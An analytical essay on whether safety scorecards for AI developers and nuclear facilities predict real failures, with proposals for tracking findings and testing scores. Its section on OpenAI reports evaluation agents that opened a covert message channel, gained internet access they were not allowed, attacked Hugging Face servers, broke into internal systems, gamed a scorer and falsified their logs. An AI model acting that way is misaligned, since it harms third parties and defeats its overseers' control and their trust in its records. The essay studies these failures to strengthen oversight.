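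FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, is more optimistic. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, he said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that companies' participation showed they cared. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and outsiders can't check what companies discuss internally. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that FLI's approach penalises open models, and a company that rejects the standard probably won't do much about the findings.

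Developers respond to each other and to the law. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first RSP, and FLI links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching American and European compliance deadlines. It is hard to find a change at a leading developer that clearly happened because of a scorecard, other than answering the scorecard's own survey. A scorecard may still help indirectly by giving a regulator or journalist a specific question to ask.

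### A company that tracks its own goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the company introduced with RSP 3.0, is the nearest thing in AI to a public list of actions and deadlines. The goals are not binding, but most have dates, and Anthropic (2026) logs the changes. On 5 May 2026, for example, it postponed preliminary work on highly isolated computer networks from 15 May to 30 September, and explained that it had moved resources to other security work.

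One of Anthropic's goals had a good test of whether it had been met. The company wanted an internal method of getting past its biological-weapons filters that worked at least as well as the methods of the outsiders it rewards for finding such weaknesses. It tried both on the same eight questions and three generations of filters, and its automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations.

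Another goal had mixed results, but Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives it the single status "retired", as of 19 October. By 1 October 2026, Anthropic was supposed to have more systematic checks that its Claude models follow the company's published principles. It kept the principles up to date and assessed its models against them, but it tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended and stopped routine checks of training data because they found nothing new.

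Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, including the old wording. But it also sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them, which Williams and Freund call grading its own homework. The RSP requires an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures.

### A follow-up procedure

An outside assessor could use the same kind of log with stricter rules:

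1. **Owner and deadline.** The company names one person for each finding, with the authority and budget to fix it, and agrees a deadline before the report is final. The assessor writes down what will count as fixed. If the company rejects a finding, it gives its reasons and the finding stays on the list as rejected.
2. **Re-test.** The company can't close a finding with a letter. If the assessor copied a decoy file in the first test, the assessor tries again. For a finding about governance, the assessor can run a drill, such as asking the safety team to halt a mock launch and seeing whether anyone overrules it.
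3. **Public count.** Every quarter, the assessor publishes how many findings are closed, open, overdue, rejected or withdrawn. An extension doesn't remove an item from the overdue count, although the assessor can note the reason.
4. **Escalation.** An overdue serious finding goes to the board after 30 days and to the regulator after 90. Without someone who can act on the list, a developer could ignore it as safely as a government can ignore an IPPAS report.

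Completion should always be measured against the original number of items. Suppose a company starts with 20 items, completes 12 and withdraws five. It has completed 60 per cent of the original list, but removing the withdrawn items would raise the figure to 80 per cent (12 of 15).

A withdrawn commitment should therefore stay on the list and count as unmet for at least the next two editions. The assessor can stop counting it as unmet earlier only if the replacement gives at least as much protection in the situation the original was meant to cover. Anthropic's pause pledge would count as unmet, because the new policy doesn't require a delay when careless competitors are close behind. The new risk reports would earn credit under transparency. For the retired goal on Claude's principles, the assessor would score each part separately and note that Anthropic announced the retirement 18 days after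 the deadline.

This rule could discourage companies from promising anything. To limit that, a developer that never promised to pause should score no better on the item than one that promised and withdrew. The list would still show the withdrawal alongside the company's reasons, so readers could judge whether those reasons are convincing.

An assessor should also leave a new pledge off the list until it is specific enough to break. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if their competitors did the same. According to FLI, neither company defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

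## Comparing scores with what later went wrong

A company can fix every problem its assessor finds and still be badly protected if the assessor looked at the wrong things. To find out, someone has to check after a failure whether earlier scores and reviews gave any warning. In the foreword to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The 2014 NTI Nuclear Materials Security Index* (2014), NTI co-chairman Sam Nunn asked readers to treat the Index as "a tool for improvement, not a perfect scorecard". That is a fair request, but to serve that purpose the Index still has to direct governments to the weaknesses that matter.

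### Good ratings and a broken camera

The first NTI Index gave the United States 78 out of 100 in January 2012. On security measures alone, the US tied for first place with Australia, Hungary and the United Kingdom, according to Physics Today's *Scorecard shows wide disparity in the security of world's weapons materials* (2012). Early on 28 July that year, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at Y-12, the uranium plant in Tennessee. They reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium, defaced it and beat on the wall with a hammer, but did not get inside.

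According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), the alarms worked and the guards knew at once that several had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. A fixed camera covering the spot had been broken for about six months. One guard used a movable camera instead, against the rules, and didn't notice the intruders although they appeared in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle for a while on the phone, and said he noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender.

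Y-12's own ratings had been as flattering as the national score. Since at least 2010, reports to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge, had indicated that the site's security systems worked as intended. Senior NNSA officials considered it one of their better sites. But the local office based its quarterly reports on the contractors' assessments of themselves, and NNSA based its high ratings on those reports, so all these favourable opinions came from the contractors.

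An independent assessment in May 2012 had found a high probability that Y-12's systems would detect intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this but pointed out that the assessment covered only the alarms. The alarms did go off in July, so the finding was probably right, but the protection failed in what happened afterward.

The best warning was a daily list of broken security equipment that both the contractors and federal officials received. The backlog was growing, partly because Y-12 classed cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", so their repair could wait. Nobody had worked out whether the faults together left part of the site exposed. Federal officials said they could not make the contractor hurry as long as it had substitute measures, such as sending a guard to look.

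An AI developer will have similar lists of disabled monitoring tools, uninvestigated alerts, and temporary exemptions from security rules. An assessor can learn a lot by asking for these lists and checking how old the oldest item is.

The break-in shows that a national score gives little information about security at a particular building on a given night, though 78 may still have been the right score for American rules.

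### Doel and Sellafield

Belgium also scored 78 in 2012. In August 2014 someone drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at the Doel nuclear plant, which shut down one of its reactors for months. This was the unsolved case that investigators blamed on an insider.

The sabotage at Doel is very weak evidence about whether Belgium's Index score was valid. The Index at that time measured protection against the theft of weapons-usable material, whereas the saboteur damaged a machine in the conventional part of the plant and stole nothing. Doel is a good example of a serious risk that the Index did not cover until NTI added a sabotage ranking in 2016.

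The part of the theft ranking that covered insiders was still relevant to Doel, because thieves and saboteurs can both be employees. The Nuclear Threat Initiative noted in 2014 that only some countries made operators plan for insiders when designing their security. Belgium's answer on insider planning would be better evidence about Doel than its total score.

IPPAS sent a team to Sellafield, in north-west England, in 2011 and a follow-up mission in 2016. In October 2024 a court fined the site's operator, Sellafield Ltd, £332,500 after it pleaded guilty to three cybersecurity offences committed between 2019 and 2023. The company had failed to protect sensitive nuclear information adequately and had not arranged required annual checks of its systems. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which brought the prosecution, said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

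The reviewers may have missed early signs of trouble or warned about them, or the problems may have begun after they left. Outsiders can't tell which because the reports are confidential, so they can't use Sellafield to judge whether IPPAS reviews are any good. A review programme that wants to learn from its mistakes would have to make this comparison internally, by rereading the old report whenever a site it visited gets into trouble.

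The dates suggest that a review of computer security goes out of date quickly. The first offences came about three years after the second visit. NTI's 2023 scoring reduced the credit for a mission only after five years, which looks generous for a subject that changes so fast. The national regulator also used its legal powers to bring the failures to court.

### The strike on Barakah

The United Arab Emirates ranked fourth of 48 for protection against sabotage in the 2026 Index, after its score for security and control measures rose from 66 to 86. This ranking looks embarrassing for NTI because a drone hit Barakah, the country's nuclear power plant, on 17 May 2026.

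But the Index came out on 15 September, four months after the strike, so the score of 86 can't be a failed prediction of it. The most recent score at the time of the strike was from 2023.

Site guards are also not meant to stop this kind of attack. Three drones crossed the western border and Emirati air defences shot down two, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE says 'terrorist' drone strike near Barakah nuclear plant 'unacceptable aggression'* (2026). The third set fire to an electrical generator outside the plant's inner perimeter. Unit 3 lost its outside power supply and switched to emergency diesel generators, but nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal. The Emirati government blamed pro-Iran militants in Iraq. Staff vetting and cybersecurity rules, which account for much of the country's improved score, would not have stopped the drone.

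The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the strike a "serious compromise of nuclear safety" but praised the staff's response, according to Space War's *UAE nuclear plant attack "serious compromise of nuclear safety"*. In October a six-person IAEA team spent eight days in the country at the government's request. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026) reports that the team acknowledged operators had restored outside power quickly. The team also recommended making critical infrastructure more resilient and coordinating safety and security better. The strike is therefore reasonable evidence that the plant could cope with losing a power supply, but it provides very little evidence about the plant's guards.

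An event counts against a score only if the score came first and covered that kind of failure. Doel does not meet the second condition, and Barakah meets neither.

### A larger test: health security and COVID-19

A few nuclear incidents can't show whether high scores generally go with better protection. The Global Health Security Index, which NTI produced with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, had a much larger test. It scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics and came out in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 appeared. Nearly every country then faced the same threat at about the same time, which has never happened in nuclear security.

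The Joint External Evaluation, in which a country volunteers to have outsiders assess its health defences in 19 areas, is a rough counterpart to IPPAS. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared both kinds of score with reported COVID-19 deaths up to 1 July 2020. Countries with better scores tended to report slightly more deaths per million, with a correlation of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluations. If preparation saved lives, higher scores should have gone with fewer deaths.

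Neither score was a significant predictor of the death rate in the researchers' fuller models, but age was. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher.

The scores from the desk-based ranking and the expert evaluation were closely correlated, at 0.82. This suggests that the two assessments measure much the same thing, but it doesn't show that what they measure protects anybody. The same caution would apply to an AI scorecard that agreed with an audit.

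Other researchers got similar results. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that the index failed its first real test, according to most published attempts to compare it with the scale of the epidemic.

Reported deaths are a poor measure of actual deaths, though, because a country needs tests, doctors and a working registry to report them. A badly prepared country may therefore report few deaths because it misses many. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for underreporting and then for age, while holding national income constant. A ratio below 1 in its results means higher scores went with fewer deaths.

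| Deaths in the first 300 days | Ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93–1.14 |
| Corrected for incomplete data | 0.93 | 0.83–1.04 |
| Corrected for incomplete data and age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

After both corrections, a 10 per cent higher index score went with about 10 per cent fewer deaths. The interval just reaches 1, so this is not strong evidence, but the association was stronger after 100 days, with a ratio of 0.84. The researchers used the same index and studied the same virus in every row of the table, and improved only their measure of the outcome.

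The result also depended on when deaths were counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with deaths per head in the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. The early and late correlations were both statistically significant, so either a critic or a defender of the index could have used data from the same countries as evidence.

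The evidence for the index is mixed. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* compared scores with excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would be normal, which depends less on how well a country diagnoses the disease. Higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association was weak from 2022 to 2024. It also shrank when the paper compared advanced economies only with each other and did the same for emerging economies. Some of the apparent benefit of preparation may therefore come from national wealth. NTI's nuclear scores would have the same problem, since they also follow national income fairly closely.

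The index probably measured something useful, but only weakly. Whether the correlation was positive or negative depended on the outcome, date and corrections used, and researchers could choose all of these after the deaths had occurred.

### OpenAI's grade and the attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI second of nine companies overall and first for risk assessment, crediting it with "strong external testing". Four days later OpenAI's models began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

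OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability internally, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent (a running copy of a model with a task to complete) was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical account, reports that they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems.

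The attack gained the agents nothing. Many had impossible tasks, and they had already worked out how to produce the answers that the test required. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check whether they had found the answers in the intended way, but the agents believed it would, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the company's own training and testing. During one training run, the model increasingly probed its surroundings for ways to cheat and sometimes earned rewards for doing so. The test also gave agents no good way to stop. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

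The warning signs began before FLI had finished collecting its evidence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known note for other agents during training |
| 26 May | An agent gets unauthorised internet access |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the message board and the internet |
| 3 June | FLI closes its evidence and sends it to the reviewers |
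| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 7 July | FLI publishes its index |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

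### Was the praise wrong?

FLI's praise for external testing may have been accurate. That part of the index covers whether outsiders can test a model before its public release, and the main cause here was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. As with the alarms at Y-12, assessors approved one part of the protection and another part failed.

Other parts of the same index were more relevant to what went wrong. FLI advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before doing so widely. The attack happened during an evaluation, so FLI did not predict it with this advice, but did identify internal models as a weak point. FLI also asked whether companies could detect and prevent misbehaviour by models in internal use. It grouped this question with three others under "existential safety", where OpenAI got a D+.

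OpenAI's D+ tied with Anthropic's for the best grade in the group, so OpenAI ranked at the top even though the grades gave reason to worry about every company. The low grades turned out to be a much better guide to what later went wrong than the ranking.

Better questions from FLI would probably not have revealed the May events. FLI acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, but in this case even an honest answer might have been wrong. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the message board, although another team had seen agents using it weeks earlier.

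An embedded evaluator with access to the logs would have had a better chance. But some OpenAI staff saw the evidence and did not understand it, so access alone might not have been enough. The evaluator would also have needed the authority to stop the test, or at least to make someone senior explain why it should continue.

### What the investigators were allowed to examine

OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days in all. They received the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to help analyse the material. Few AI developers have given outsiders this much access after an embarrassing failure.

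METR's investigation mainly examined the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, which limits what it can show. It did not cover the earlier training incidents, the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's investigation or the repairs OpenAI planned. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

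At Y-12, the inspector general could ask why the overseers had missed the signs, and that inquiry became one of the most useful parts of the report. OpenAI is fairly candid in admitting that the wider implications "were not yet understood" when testing resumed, but the public has to rely largely on the company's own account of why its staff missed the signs.

METR also discloses that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, and that this worry influenced some judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. A legal duty to admit investigators after a serious incident would remove most of this pressure, because the next developer could not refuse.

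The agents also researched how to alter the records of their actions, a problem with no close parallel at Y-12. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and it had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts because each one was extremely long. Investigators of such incidents will need logs that the models can't access.

METR has since called for independent investigations that also trace the causes of such misbehaviour. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had encouraged it and whether the developer's fixes would address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The question about fixes matters most to anyone rating the company next year. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower first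 inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

### Why the best-graded companies report more incidents

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed break-ins by models under evaluation in 2026. They and OpenAI are the four highest-graded companies in FLI's July index. The other five companies do not appear to have disclosed anything comparable.

If disclosure were unrelated to grades, the chance that the four disclosing companies would be the top four is 1 in 126. Taken at face value, this is statistically significant evidence that companies with better safety grades have more incidents.

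That conclusion is almost certainly wrong. A company can report a break-in only if it notices it, which takes logs, monitoring and staff who review them, and it must then decide to tell people. FLI rewards companies for reporting serious incidents, so reporting them can raise both a company's grade and its incident count. The leading companies also build more capable models and presumably run more hacking tests, which gives them more opportunities for this sort of accident.

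The 1 in 126 figure also makes the result look stronger than it is, because the companies did not act independently. Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when every developer had a reason to review its records.

The pandemic data had the same problem, but researchers could partly correct for it. Without a correction, an AI developer that keeps no logs may look the safest. Excusing every incident as a sign of openness would be just as wrong, though. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

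Records of nuclear security failures have a similar bias. The failures at Y-12 and Sellafield are famous partly because an American inspector general published a report and a British regulator went to court. The IAEA's director general said in 2013 that the agency receives reports of more than a hundred incidents of theft and other unauthorised activity involving nuclear and radioactive material every year. But it depends on governments for these reports, so a country that reports few incidents may have good security or may be withholding information.

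### How little a few cases can settle

Even with perfect disclosure, serious breaches are too rare to test a nuclear ranking quickly. Suppose that each country in the lower half of the ranking has a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach each year, compared with 1 per cent in the upper half. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an analyst would need about 2,350 years of observation for each half. With 11 countries in each, that would take more than two centuries.

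Countries also differ in how many chances they have to fail. If every site has a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious breach each year, a country with one site will have a breach every 200 years on average. A country with 100 equally good sites has a 39 per cent chance of at least one breach in any year (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Its record will look much worse although each site is just as safe. AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI, for example, launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the attack. Assessors therefore have to count incidents per test or per hour of use.

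Incidents are more frequent in AI, but there are few companies to compare. A natural check is to rank the nine companies in FLI's index by grade and by safety record, then calculate the rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies. A value of 1 means the two orders match exactly. With nine companies, the correlation must reach about 0.70 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

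A largely accurate scorecard can fail this test because of one company. Suppose the grades match the safety records perfectly, except that the top-graded company has the seventh-best record and the six companies behind it each move up a place. The squared differences in rank then add up to 42, and the correlation is 0.65, which is too low to pass. A useless scorecard could also pass by luck, especially if its publisher tried several definitions of an incident and reported the best result.

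### A way to check an AI scorecard

When a publisher releases a scorecard, before anything has gone wrong, it should state what each part of the score predicts and over what period. For example, a high score for external testing might predict that outsiders will find fewer serious flaws in a product within a year of its release. It would not predict anything about break-ins by internal models, so nobody could later cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence for or against it. If the publisher can't name any event that a high score on an indicator should make less likely, it should label that indicator a measure of disclosure or good governance instead of safety.

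The publisher could also state each company's chance of a serious incident in the coming year, then score each forecast by its squared error once the year is over. A forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04 if nothing happens and 0.64 if something does, and a lower average is better. The publisher would then compare its average with that of a baseline forecast that gives every company the same chance. If forecasts based on the grades don't beat the baseline over several years, the grades add no information about incidents.

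The assessor also needs a log of near misses, because these are far more common than disasters. OpenAI's record between 12 May and 5 July would have supplied several entries, including unauthorised internet access and an alert that staff decided not to act on. Each entry should give the date of the event, who noticed it and when, and how many tests were running. The delay before detection is itself a useful measure. Staff will need to know that a long list won't automatically lower the company's grade, or they will stop adding to it.

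To adjust for disclosure, the assessor can compare the company's log with incidents that outsiders find independently, such as those reported by victims or security researchers. This borrows a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. If a company logs *a* incidents, outsiders find *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. Two invented companies show why this matters:

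| | In the company's log | Found by outsiders | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 12 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| Company B | 3 | 6 | 1 | 18 |

A simple count makes Company A look four times as bad as Company B. The estimate suggests that they had the same number of incidents and that B missed or concealed most of its own. The estimate is very rough because only one incident appears on both of B's lists, and it will be too low if both lists tend to contain the same conspicuous incidents. Still, the share of outsiders' discoveries that a company had already logged (four in six for A, one in six for B) is a much fairer test of its candour than the length of its log.

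After a serious incident, somebody should reread the earlier assessment alongside the investigation and decide which of three things happened: the assessor never examined the part that failed, examined it and wrongly approved it, or gave a warning that the company ignored. The first calls for a new indicator and the second for a better test. The third is a failure of follow-up, which changing the score won't fix. The original assessors shouldn't make this judgement, because they will be tempted to decide that the failure was out of scope.
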